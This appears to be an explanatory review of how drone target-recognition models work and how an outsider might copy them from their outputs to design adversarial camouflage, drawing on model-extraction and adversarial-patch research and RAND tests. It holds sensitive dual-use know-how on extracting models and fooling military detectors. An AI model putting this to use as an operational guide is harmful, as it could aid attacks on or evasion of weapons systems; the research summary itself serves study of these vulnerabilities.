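# Inferring a drone's target-recognition model to design camouflage that defeats it

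## How a drone recognises targets and what an outsider can observe

Automatic target recognition is the use of software to find and label military objects, such as vehicles or people, in sensor data. On a small drone the sensor is usually a video or thermal camera, and the software is often a neural network, a mathematical function whose many adjustable numbers, called parameters, come from training on labelled images. These networks make mistakes that people do not. According to the 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute, two research groups independently found an effective way in 2013 to compute small changes to an input that make a network's answer wrong. An input altered this way is called an adversarial example. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that has the same effect when it appears in the camera's view, and adversarial camouflage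 is a computed pattern over much or all of an object's surface.

Ordinary camouflage is meant to fool human vision, which works much the same way in everyone. To fool a model instead, the designer of adversarial camouflage needs some knowledge of how that model, or a similar one, responds to images. An army hiding its trucks from enemy drones seldom has this knowledge, and how much it can gain depends on what the model outputs and who receives that output.

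### One camera frame, from lens to control surface

A drone's software usually includes an object detector, which finds the objects in an image, draws a box around each and labels it. An image classifier, by contrast, assigns one label to the whole image. Detectors of the widely used YOLO family ("You Only Look Once") predict the boxes and class probabilities in one pass through the network, as *YOLO26* (2025) explains, which makes them fast enough for small onboard computers. *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning* (2026) describes a system for finding people from the air in which each detection consists of the coordinates of two corners of the box, a label and a confidence score. Some detectors also compute an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain any object at all.

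The software then discards every detection whose score falls below a threshold. A box with a score of 0.62 is kept at a threshold of 0.5 and discarded at 0.7. Raising the threshold reduces false detections but also removes some real ones, and *About an Automating Annotation Method for Robot Markers* (2026) describes this trade-off for YOLO. The right threshold also varies by location. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026), a threshold tuned to allow one false detection per frame let through as many as 3.08 per frame at new locations, even with no attacker involved. Height also makes detection harder. At 117 metres, a person covers so few pixels that the best settings of one small YOLO model needed as much computation as 4 to 24 standard passes for each 4K frame.

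A tracker follows one chosen object from frame to frame, whereas a detector can process each frame independently. In the usual design, described in *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), the tracker keeps a template frame showing the chosen object and searches each new frame for the best match. It returns several candidate boxes with scores, and the highest-scoring box becomes the output. The tracker needs no label for the object, so it will follow a truck, a bush or a shadow equally well if that is what the template contains. Because detectors take a lot of computation to run, some designs combine one with a less demanding matching method, such as the correlation filter used in *Learning Approach to Efficient Vision-based Active Tracking of a Flying Target* (2025).

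The drone then steers by the box, so an error in the box can cause an error in the flight. In Xie and colleagues' architecture, an outer loop turns the box into navigation commands, and an inner loop in the flight controller keeps the aircraft stable as it carries them out. If the box drifts left of centre, the drone yaws left. The size of the box serves as a proxy for distance. *Autonomous Tracking and Terminal Guidance of Moving Targets for Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2026) divides the flight into a path to the area, a tracking phase that keeps the target in view, and a terminal phase that lines the aircraft up for impact.

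### What the operator still does

On many armed drones, a person chooses the target and the software only tracks it. This was generally the case in mid-2025, when *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) described "machine vision" in Ukraine as software that memorises an image of a target and locks on to it. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* calls the same feature "last-mile targeting" and explains that the pilot clicks on an object on the screen and the drone keeps flying towards it after jamming cuts the link. Older versions track a set of pixels and lose them when a vehicle drives through shadow, while newer ones recognise the object and keep tracking it. The founder of one company selling them says a brigade's hit rate rose from 20% to 80%, but this figure is preliminary and comes from an interested party.

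The Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, can track a target without classifying it. According to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the operator designates a target and the onboard software follows a contrast-rich moving object. A pattern computed to change a detector's label would have no label to change in such a drone. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 version in September 2025.

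By 2026 recognition had moved further on board. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* counts more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision in use, including networks that detect equipment and personnel, and states that a human operator makes the final decision on target and engagement. Konyk's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* reports the ministry's description of mid-range drones that lock on automatically once the software identifies the designated equipment. In TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of Ukraine's Azov Corps was more candid, saying that the drones can recognise and engage a target without human involvement, but that the unit's policy is to leave the strike to the operator. An observer on the ground cannot see that policy,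 which the unit can change overnight.

Some Russian drones appear to have no operator at the end of the flight. CSIS reports that the V2U carries an Nvidia computer and reportedly a trained YOLOv5 detector, and that examples recovered in late 2025 had no modem. CSIS also writes that the V2U recognises objects by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification", which is hard to reconcile with YOLOv5, a detector that attaches a class label to each box. On 6 July 2026 a drone with the same kind of computer killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the *New York Times* investigation, reports that Ukrainian specialists judged the attack autonomous because the drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator's link, they sent no radio signals, and their code showed what kinds of target the software had learned to recognise.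 These drones were Molniyas too, so the same airframe can carry either a lock that classifies nothing or a recogniser that picks its own target, and someone watching it approach cannot tell which it has.

### Why a computed pattern changes the output

A detector computes its score from the pixel values. The gradient of the score gives, for each pixel, how fast the score changes as that pixel gets brighter. An attacker who knows the gradient therefore knows which pixels to brighten and which to darken.

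In the simplest case, the model multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a linear score. The gradient of this score is the set of weights. Suppose an image has four pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and the model reports a truck when the score exceeds 1.5. The computed change lowers pixels with positive weights by 0.1 and raises pixels with negative weights by 0.1. The aimless change also moves each pixel by 0.1, but without regard to the weights.

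| | Weight | Original | Computed change | Aimless change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | +2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Pixel 2 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Pixel 3 | +3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Pixel 4 | −2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Score** | | **1.9** | **1.1** | **1.9** |
| **Output** | | truck | nothing | truck |

The computed change lowers the score by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.8, so the model no longer detects the truck. The aimless change is just as large at every pixel, but its effects cancel.

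The gap between computed and random changes widens as the number of pixels grows. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that if an image has *n* pixels, the weights have average size *m* and each pixel may change by at most *ε*, the score can shift by *ε* × *m* × *n*. For 10,000 pixels, weights of size 0.01 and a change of 0.02 (about five of the 255 brightness steps in a typical digital image), the shift is 2.0. Random changes of the same size would typically move the score by about 0.02. A smear of mud or a random blotch pattern is therefore a poor substitute for a computed pattern, because most of its effects cancel unless it covers the features the model relies on.

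Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by a quarter of the brightness range. A neural network is not linear, so its gradient is accurate only near the image where it was computed. Their fast gradient sign method still treats the network as linear and takes one step in the direction that increases its error. This made a small network for handwritten digits misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. They concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. That explanation has not held up well, because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured more non-linearity along the attack direction than along random ones. The four-pixel example therefore shows why direction matters, but it predicts only roughly how far a real score will move.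 Later methods take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

The model's owner can respond by training it on adversarial examples with their correct labels. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this, the network's error rate on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. NIST counts this among the few defences that have stood up to stronger attacks, though it usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images somewhat.

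Painting a vehicle also gives an attacker much less control than editing a digital file. The attacker can change only the object's surface, and the pattern has to work despite changes in distance, angle and light, and despite the camera's limits. NIST adds that detectors are harder to fool than classifiers, because the pattern must defeat many candidate boxes at different scales.

### What the attacker wants to happen

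The most obvious aim is to make the detector miss the truck, which means the pattern must push the score of every box around it below the threshold. The pattern has to do this for most of the approach, because detection in a single frame may be enough to start a lock. Once the tracker has a template, the pattern may even help it follow the truck, since the template includes the pattern and a bold one is easy to match.

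A detector mislabels a truck when it still draws a box around it but scores another class higher than "truck". The other class can be whichever is nearest or one the attacker has picked. The wrong label protects the truck only if something downstream acts on it, because an operator who looks at the video will still see a truck.

A false detection occurs when a score rises above the threshold where no target exists, so that the drone wastes its warhead or the operator's attention. Inflatable and wooden decoys are meant to cause false detections by resembling real equipment. Ukraine's defence ministry, as Konyk reports, says its drones tell decoys from equipment by comparing shape, surface and engine heat, but gives no error rates. A computed pattern meant to cause a false detection need not look like a vehicle to a person.

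An attacker may also manipulate the drone's movement rather than its detection. Xie and colleagues point out that an operator can resume tracking by selecting a lost target again, whereas a pattern that shrinks the tracker's box draws the drone closer, until it can be caught in a net or crashes.

### How much the attacker knows

Researchers classify attacks by what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither, though some attackers can still query the model by giving it inputs and observing its responses.

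An attacker learns much more from each query if the model returns a score rather than only a label. If the four-pixel model returns its score, and brightening pixel 1 by 0.1 raises that score by 0.2, the pixel's weight must be 2. Three more queries reveal the other weights. If the model returns only "truck" or "nothing", most small changes don't affect the output, so the attacker has to find images on the boundary where the label flips. Even label-only access is enough against classifiers, and NIST says recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. But these methods use digital images and a model that returns results immediately, with no limit on queries.

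| What the attacker has | How the attacker can design a pattern | How this might arise with a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and parameters | Compute the gradient | Leaked files, or a captured drone with readable memory |
| Scores for chosen images | Estimate the gradient from changes in score | The drone's software running on a bench, with scores exposed |
| Labels only | Search for the point where the label flips | A similar set-up that shows only final decisions |
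| Outward behaviour only | Compare what happens to treated and untreated objects | Watching drones in flight |
| Nothing about the target model | Design on another model and hope that the pattern transfers | Any unfamiliar drone |

NIST's categories don't separately cover an attacker who sees only a drone's outward behaviour, because even its black-box attacker receives the model's predictions. Its gray-box category, in which the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, fits the war in Ukraine rather well. Much of the Ukrainian software builds on open models such as YOLOv8, according to the Kyiv Independent, and CSIS names YOLOv5 on the Russian side. An adversary can download the same architecture but not the final parameters, because developers retrain these models on their own images. Ukraine's ministry, for example, offers its companies a labelled set of 5 million battlefield frames.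 The attacker can still build a substitute model and design the pattern on that, but whether the pattern also works against the real model is an open question in each case.

### What shows from the ground

A drone's onboard model normally sends its bounding boxes, labels and scores to the flight controller, and perhaps to the drone's operator. People on the ground see only the drone's movements and actions, such as turning, following, striking or flying on, and each of these has several possible causes.

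A drone may turn because its detector has found something, but it may equally have reached a waypoint on a route planned around air defences, or have a fault. In a demonstration that the Kyiv Independent attended, light rain blurred an autonomous drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it corrected itself.

Even specialists with video may be unable to tell whether software or a person is steering a drone as it follows a target. The maker of the Russian Lancet attack drone says it can engage fast-moving targets, and its upgrades reportedly include better automatic guidance in the final phase. Ukrainian technical specialists who discussed the strike footage with CSIS thought the flight path looked more like that of a drone under human control. Yet a Lancet operator has described switching on an AI feature that "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. Both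 accounts may be true if they describe different flights.

Misses can mislead an observer in the same way. ISW describes footage of a Lancet that locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment into a pile of debris. This looks like a recognition or tracking failure, but the footage alone is not enough to tell which. The drone in Zaporizhzhia also missed its intended target, but according to The Insider, it did so because it failed to get round a building near the petrol station. An observer who knew only where it exploded might have thought it was aiming for the propane tanks, whose appearance it had reportedly learned to recognise.

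A drone may fly past a painted truck because the paint worked, because the operator had orders to wait for fuel tankers, or because the truck was too far away. One Ukrainian developer told reporters in 2025 that the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. A run of escapes can also be luck. If drones strike one in ten of the plain trucks they pass, five painted trucks in a row would escape 59% of the time even if the paint did nothing (0.9⁵), and it would take 29 straight escapes to bring that probability below 5%. Even 29 escapes would not show that the paint worked, since the painted trucks might also have driven at night or on quieter roads. Anyone trying to judge the zebra stripes that appeared on Russian trucks in 2026 faces these problems.

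Intercepted video occasionally reveals more. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video feed that Russian forces intercepted from a Ukrainian drone, which showed the terminal guidance locking on to its target. Such a feed can show an outsider which object the tracker is following and when it locked on. But someone else planned the flight, so the outsider can't choose what the camera looks at.

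## Copying an image classifier from its answers

A customer of an online image classifier can study the model much more easily than someone watching a drone can, because the customer can submit any image and get a label back within a second. In 2016 researchers showed that such a customer could build a copy of the classifier, called model extraction, and use the copy to design images that fool the original.

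### The attack on MetaMind, Amazon and Google

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) began by uploading 50,000 images of handwritten digits to MetaMind, a company that trained neural networks online for its customers. After 36 hours, MetaMind gave them access to a classifier that was right 94.97% of the time. They could not see its architecture, its parameters or how MetaMind had trained it. They could only submit an image and receive a label from 0 to 9.

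From there they acted as an attacker who has never seen the training images. Their method has four steps:

1. The attacker collects a few images of the right general kind and asks the target to label them. One run started from 150 digits in a standard test set, and another from 100 digits that the researchers wrote on a laptop trackpad.
2. The attacker trains a network of their own, the substitute model, to give the same labels.
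3. The attacker makes new images by moving every pixel a tenth of the brightness range in the direction that changes the substitute's output fastest. The target labels these too, and the attacker retrains the substitute on the enlarged set. Each round doubles the number of images and concentrates queries where the label is likely to change, which is where the decision boundary lies.
4. The attacker computes adversarial examples on the substitute, whose gradient is fully known, and submits them to the target to see whether they transfer.

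The choice of queries matters a great deal. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise instead, the substitutes failed to learn.

After six rounds, the substitute trained from test-set digits was 81.20% accurate, and the one trained from trackpad digits was 67.00%. The researchers then altered 10,000 digits with the fast gradient sign method, changing each pixel by 0.3 of the brightness range. MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the digits made using the first substitute and 78.72% of those made using the second. Papernot and colleagues give the number of queries as 6,400, which is 100 images doubled six times. By the same arithmetic, the run that started from 150 images would have needed 9,600.

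They repeated the attack on digit classifiers at Amazon and Google, using either a neural network or a logistic regression as the substitute. A logistic regression adds up weighted pixels and converts the total to a probability. The table gives the share of altered digits that each target mislabelled.

| Queries | Amazon, network substitute | Amazon, logistic substitute | Google, network substitute | Google, logistic substitute |
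|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 (refined method) | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The refined method saves queries by extending only a random sample of the images in later rounds and by periodically reversing the direction of the step.

The attacks achieved these high rates against easy targets. The images were greyscale and 28 pixels square. Amazon's documentation showed that its model was itself a logistic regression, so the 96.19% comes from copying one linear model with another. The Amazon and Google classifiers also misclassified about 8% of unaltered digits. A change of 0.3 is about 77 of the 255 brightness steps, which is obvious even if a person can still read the digit.

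Papernot and colleagues had trained every target model themselves, on data they uploaded to their own accounts, so no one had copied a company's own product. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service they used was meant for customers' data and was separate from Cloud Vision, which Google had trained on large amounts of its own data.

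A test on traffic signs comes a little closer to a drone's task. Papernot and colleagues trained a classifier for 43 kinds of sign on their own machine and copied it from 500 or 1,000 starting images. With the same change of 0.3, the original classifier mislabelled between 64.24% and 69.03% of the altered signs.

They also tried the attack on digit classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples. Training with changes of 0.3 reduced the attack's success rate to 1.31%. When the training used changes of only 0.15, examples computed directly on the target fooled it 10.12% of the time, but examples computed on the substitute fooled it 38.54% of the time. The training had flattened the target's gradient around ordinary images without moving the decision boundary far enough away, and the substitute still had a usable gradient. An owner who tests a model using only its own gradient may therefore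 think it is safer than it is.

### Accuracy and fidelity

A copy of a classifier can be judged by its accuracy or its fidelity. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) defines accuracy as how often the copy gives the correct label, and fidelity as how often it gives the same label as the target model, right or wrong. The two goals conflict whenever the target model makes mistakes. If it labels 90 of 100 images correctly, a copy that labels all 100 correctly agrees with it on only 90.

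A camouflage designer needs a copy with high fidelity, meaning that it gives the same answers as the drone's model, including the wrong ones. Camouflage works by exploiting those mistakes. Someone who wants to sell a rival service instead needs accuracy, meaning correct labels. If the drone's model mistakes trucks under a certain kind of net for bushes, a copy that labels those trucks correctly would lead the designer to reject a net that works.

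Unfortunately for the designer, a classifier's mistakes are the hardest part to copy. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) copied three classifiers of small colour photographs using only the labels they returned. With 45,000 queries and the same architecture as the target, the copies matched 95–98% of the target's correct labels but only 21–51% of its wrong ones. One copy agreed with its target on 93.5% of test images, mostly images that both classified correctly, but reproduced only about a fifth of the target's mistakes.

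Copies also agree with the target less often on altered images. In an experiment on pictures of clothing, Jagielski and colleagues found that copies agreed with the target on 93.4% of ordinary test images but 67.1% of adversarial examples. Even copies that started from the target's initial parameters and saw the training images in the same order agreed on only 73.6% of the adversarial examples. A designer who tests a copy on photographs of plain trucks will therefore overestimate how well it predicts the target's response to camouflaged ones.

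A substitute with 67% accuracy fooled MetaMind's classifier so often because a substitute doesn't have to match its target exactly for attacks to transfer. The change that carries an image across the substitute's boundary only has to carry it across the target's boundary as well, and Papernot and colleagues found that the two models' gradients were correlated. On traffic signs, images made with their least accurate substitute transferred about as well as the others or better, and they saw no strong link between a substitute's accuracy and its success. *D-ADD* (2025) also notes that copies built for adversarial attacks are much less accurate than copies built to do the target's job.

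A large change to an image can also make up for a poor copy of the model. When Oliynyk and colleagues tested transfer with a method that makes only tiny changes, between 0% and 16% of the examples fooled the target model, and they suspected that the changes were too small. Camouflage can use larger changes because the paint on a truck doesn't have to be imperceptible.

### Scores and labels

All these attacks used labels alone, although Amazon's service also returned probabilities, which Papernot and colleagues threw away. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how much such scores are worth. A logistic regression for two classes computes the probability *p* from the pixels *x*, the weights *w* and a constant *b*:

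*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w·x* + *b*)), which rearranges to ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w·x* + *b*

Each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. With *d* pixels there are *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 queries are normally enough to find them all. Tramèr and colleagues copied a digit classifier on Amazon's service this way in 650 queries and 70 seconds, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested. Using only labels, without scores, they still matched more than 99% of the input space for several kinds of model, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

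An attacker who sees only labels needs more queries to copy the four-pixel truck detector from the previous section than one who sees scores. The original image scored 1.9 and the threshold is 1.5, so the label "truck" disappears once the score drops by 0.4. Darkening pixel 1 alone by 0.2 is enough, as is darkening pixel 3 alone by about 0.133. The attacker can find each of these points by repeatedly halving the search interval, which takes about ten queries for a precision of 0.001. The ratio of the two changes shows that pixel 3 has 1.5 times the weight of pixel 1. Covering all four pixels this way takes about 40 queries and gives only relative weights, whereas five queries that return scores give the weights themselves.

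Neural networks have no such simple solution, but scores usually help with them too. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, every earlier study that compared scores with labels found that scores produced better copies. In one of them, 100,000 queries gave a copy with 88.2% accuracy from scores and 53.6% from labels. The advantage can vanish when the query images are badly chosen. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a 2026 survey, reports that querying a medical classifier with unrelated images produced copies with only 37.06% accuracy from scores and 40.15% from labels.

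Cryptographers have also tried to recover a network's parameters from labels alone. In 2025 one group reported doing this in polynomial time, so the work grows as a power of the network's size rather than exponentially. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes this for deep networks. The attack requires inputs that make each neuron switch on or off, but some neurons are almost always on, and finding inputs that switch them off gets exponentially harder with depth.

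Progress since then has been quick but on a small scale. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up one of the most demanding steps, sorting the collected data points into consistent groups. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) carried out the whole attack on networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and their copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of labels. For comparison, the larger classifiers that Oliynyk and colleagues copied have about 21 million parameters.

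### Query budgets

A query budget is the largest number of queries an attacker can make before money, time or the model's owner stops them. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that most experiments used fewer than 50,000 queries, very often between 10,000 and 50,000. Attacks without any real images usually needed millions. The review also cites a survey of practitioners about deployed systems, in which most models allowed outsiders no queries at all, and some allowed fewer than 100 or fewer than 1,000. But unlimited access was the second most common answer, so the budget depends heavily on the system.

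The review also explains why nobody can say how many queries are needed for a given rate of transfer. Twelve of the papers measured transfer, but they used different methods and changes ranging from 0.01 to 0.9 of the brightness range, so their success rates are not comparable.

The images an attacker already has can matter more than the number of queries. Jagielski and colleagues used 250 queries to make a copy of a small-photograph classifier, and the copy was 87.98% accurate, but they also had all 50,000 of the original's training images, without labels. Training on the 250 labelled images alone gave 53.35% accuracy. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, 1,000 queries produced a copy with 84.5% accuracy when the images came from the target model's own dataset, 71.6% with a similar dataset and 68.3% with synthetic images.

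An attacker who tests a copy only on synthetic images can also overestimate how closely it matches the original model. One copy built from 1,000 synthetic images agreed with the original on 88.7% of other synthetic images but on only 65.9% of real ones. An army that wants to hide its trucks could instead photograph them from its own drones, but it would still lack the enemy model's labels for those photographs.

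### Copying an object detector

Drones usually carry detectors, which are harder to copy than classifiers because the copy must learn where objects are as well as what they are. In *MEAOD*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2023) copied detectors from the YOLO family and one of another design. The attacker could submit any image and received the boxes, labels and confidence scores. The attacker also knew which classes the target recognised and had a large collection of similar images.

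The method queries the target with images for which the substitute's predictions are uncertain, either about an object's class or about where its box should go. It then adds pictures from the internet for classes that are rare in the collection. With 10,000 queries and no knowledge of the target's architecture, the substitutes reached 65–85% of the target's mean average precision, a standard measure of how well a detector finds and labels objects. Knowing the architecture helped only slightly. More queries improved performance until it levelled off at about 86% of the target's.

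These figures measure accuracy. Li and colleagues did not report how often a copy missed the same objects as the original model, and they state that their copies learn too little about the original's decision boundary for a digital watermark to carry over. A copy with 85% of the original's performance could therefore detect objects well but still be a poor guide to camouflage.

They also found a limitation that matters for drones. A classifier must label any image, even a meaningless one, and some attacks exploit this. A detector typically returns nothing for out-of-distribution images, meaning those unlike its training images, so an attacker who doesn't know roughly what the model looks for would get no detections from most queries.

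### From an online service to a drone in flight

The attacks above depend on control over the input. Papernot and colleagues changed each pixel by exactly a tenth of the brightness range and knew that the target received that image. A soldier can repaint a truck, but the drone's height, angle and distance, the weather and the camera settings also affect the image that reaches the model. Tramèr and colleagues call a query indirect when the attacker supplies a raw input that other software processes before it reaches the model. A truck filmed by a passing drone is a very indirect query, since the attacker never learns the pixel values.

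Queries to a drone are also scarce and dangerous. In 2016 Google's minimum price for queries to another customer's model was $0.50 per 1,000, so 800 queries would have cost 40 cents. A single query to an attack drone can destroy a truck and kill its crew. The clearest evidence of how a one-way drone classified a target is its strike, which also destroys the drone.

The answer is unreliable too, because any movement of the drone has several possible causes. Information theory puts a limit on what such noisy answers can convey. Suppose the model either detects a truck or does not, and the drone's visible behaviour matches this result 80% of the time. One observation then carries at most

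1 − H(0.2) = 1 − 0.722 ≈ 0.28 bits,

where H(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*) measures the uncertainty that an error rate of *q* introduces. A reliable two-way label carries up to one bit. If behaviour matches the label only 60% of the time, the limit falls to 0.03 bits.

The next table converts some published query counts into sightings, assuming 0.28 bits per sighting and one bit per query. This may understate how many sightings the drone's observer would need, because a label from ten classes can carry up to 3.3 bits and scores can carry more.

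| Experiment | Queries | Equivalent sightings |
|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues, with all the training images | 250 | about 900 |
| Papernot and colleagues, Amazon and Google | 800 | about 2,900 |
| Li and colleagues, detectors | 10,000 | about 36,000 |
| Oliynyk and colleagues, largest label-only attack | 45,000 | about 162,000 |

Even these totals are optimistic. The figure of 0.28 bits applies only if the model detects a truck in half of the sightings. If it detects a truck in only one sighting in twenty, each sighting provides about 0.06 bits. The sightings would also have to be independent and involve the same model, but developers retrain their models, and drones that look identical can run different software.

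Ten sightings carry at most 2.8 bits of information. At best, that is enough to pick one of about seven equally likely explanations, such as which of a few known detectors the drone carries, but far too little to train a copy. Methods such as HopSkipJump, which search for the decision boundary directly instead of training a copy, also need inputs that the attacker can adjust in small steps.

An attacker who can run the drone's software on a bench is in roughly the same position as the online customer, but can make as many queries as the hardware can process. The attacker may not need queries at all. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle vision, also lists reverse engineering, access to model files and side channels (unintended signals such as how long a computation takes).

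A single search of arXiv, an archive of research preprints, found no public demonstration of anyone copying a drone's recognition model from its behaviour alone. The search did not cover news or military reports, and an army that had managed this would have good reason to keep it secret. The closest drone study, *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khazraei, Meng and Pajic, 2023), did not copy a model, but made a simulated drone worse at following a ground vehicle or landing on one by altering its camera images and sensor data.

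*Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) is closer in method. It describes copying a control policy, a model that chooses actions, through imitation learning, which trains a copy to act as the original does. However, those actions are the policy's own output, while a drone's movements are only an indirect result of what its detector computes.

Researchers rarely run tests on real products, even ones they can buy. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that many studies had shown printed patterns transferring between academic models, but very few had tried them on a commercial car.

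## RAND's tests of attacker knowledge and patches seen from a drone

An army that cannot query an enemy drone's model may still know something about it, such as its architecture or the kind of images it was trained on. In 2022 researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, measured how much such knowledge helps an attacker. They also printed adversarial patches, fixed them to a Jeep in the Californian desert and filmed it from a drone.

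In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) imagined a conflict in which the US Department of Defense searches for an enemy asset with cameras, radar and intercepted signals, and analyses the data with software. They considered only attacks that hide the asset and left decoys for later work. The detectors they ran on the desert footage used Faster R-CNN, a 2015 design.

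### What each piece of knowledge was worth

The first experiment used CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 pixels square and showing one of ten kinds of object, such as a truck, a ship or a dog. The defender's model was a small three-layer neural network that labelled 73% of unaltered images correctly. Published models are much more accurate, but the researchers had many networks to train and chose one that trained quickly.

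The attacker used the fast gradient sign method to alter 10,000 images that the defender's model had never seen. An attacker with full knowledge computed the gradient on the defender's model. Attackers with less knowledge trained a substitute model and relied on transfer, meaning that images altered to fool the substitute would also fool the defender's model. Zhang and colleagues assumed that an attacker who did not know the architecture of the defender's model would guess it wrong.

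| What the attacker knew | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 65 | 8% |
| Architecture and training data | 63 | 10% |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Neither | 55 | 18% |

Even the least informed attacker brought the model's accuracy most of the way down to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. Knowing either the architecture or the training data lowered accuracy by only another two or three percentage points, while knowing both lowered it by eight. Also knowing the parameters lowered it by two more.

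The attacker with neither trained a proxy on its own labelled data and, unlike Papernot and colleagues, sent no queries to the target. An army facing an unfamiliar drone is in a similar position, but it may not know the classes or have images so similar to the defender's. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the attack worked so well because CIFAR-10 is very homogeneous, which let the attacker train a model much like the defender's.

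To test this, they heavily blurred the attacker's training images, as if the two sides had used different cameras or resolutions. The defender's accuracy then fell to 20%, compared with 18% without the blurring. But blurring is a mild change, since two armies' image collections could also differ in the vehicles, viewing angles, seasons and landscapes they contain.

Zhang and colleagues advised the Department of Defense to prioritize protecting parameters and training data. Their results offer little support for ranking data above architecture, since knowing only the architecture helped the attacker by one point more than knowing only the data. Retraining the networks from different random starting points could easily reverse a gap that small. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that leaked details gave the attacker only a minor advantage in these tests, and recommended similar tests on the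 military's real models.

The experiment shows that an attacker who understands the task may not need the target model, at least when the attacker can change every pixel. It does not predict how often a drone would miss a painted truck. Any wrong label counted as a success, including "car" for a truck, although a drone might attack either. The classifier also did not have to locate objects within an image, and the altered images stayed digital, so the test left out the effects of printing, the air and a camera lens.

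### Replacement models and scrambled images

Zhang and colleagues tried two defences on the same classifier. In the first, the owner splits the training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each and deploys only one. If an enemy steals that model's parameters, the owner replaces it with one of the others, so the enemy no longer has the parameters of the model in use.

The drawback is that each model learns from less data. When the researchers trained three models on a third of the data each, the attacker with no knowledge reduced their accuracy to 10–12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data.

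Assuming an attack is certain, these figures give a rough break-even point for the probability *p* that the enemy steals the parameters. A single model keeps 8% accuracy if they are stolen and 18% if not, for an average of 18 − 10*p* percent. The replacement models keep about 11% either way, so they do better only when *p* is above about 0.7. Using 10% or 12% instead of 11% moves the break-even point to 0.8 or 0.6. Zhang and colleagues likewise concluded that keeping replacement models makes sense only when theft is very likely.

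This calculation overstates the benefit of keeping spare models, because it assumes that the owner notices a theft immediately and that the stolen model doesn't help an attacker defeat its replacement. An army whose drones regularly come down intact in enemy territory might well face a high risk of theft, but it could also use up three models quickly.

The other defence scrambles each image before the model receives it, for example by shuffling its pixels. This made attacks much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the model, as long as the attacker could not reproduce the scrambling. But shuffling destroys the patterns among neighbouring pixels that this kind of network relies on, and the model's accuracy fell by 20%. A drone would also have to carry the scrambling rule, and someone who captured the drone might find it.

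### The flights over the Jeep

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the technical details of the flights. A hired drone photographer followed a Jeep Wrangler around a desert property in Kern County, California, and recorded 22 videos. Most of the footage was shot from 400 feet (122 metres), but some was shot while the drone climbed, descended or swooped towards the Jeep. Glare, dust and trees made the Jeep harder to detect.

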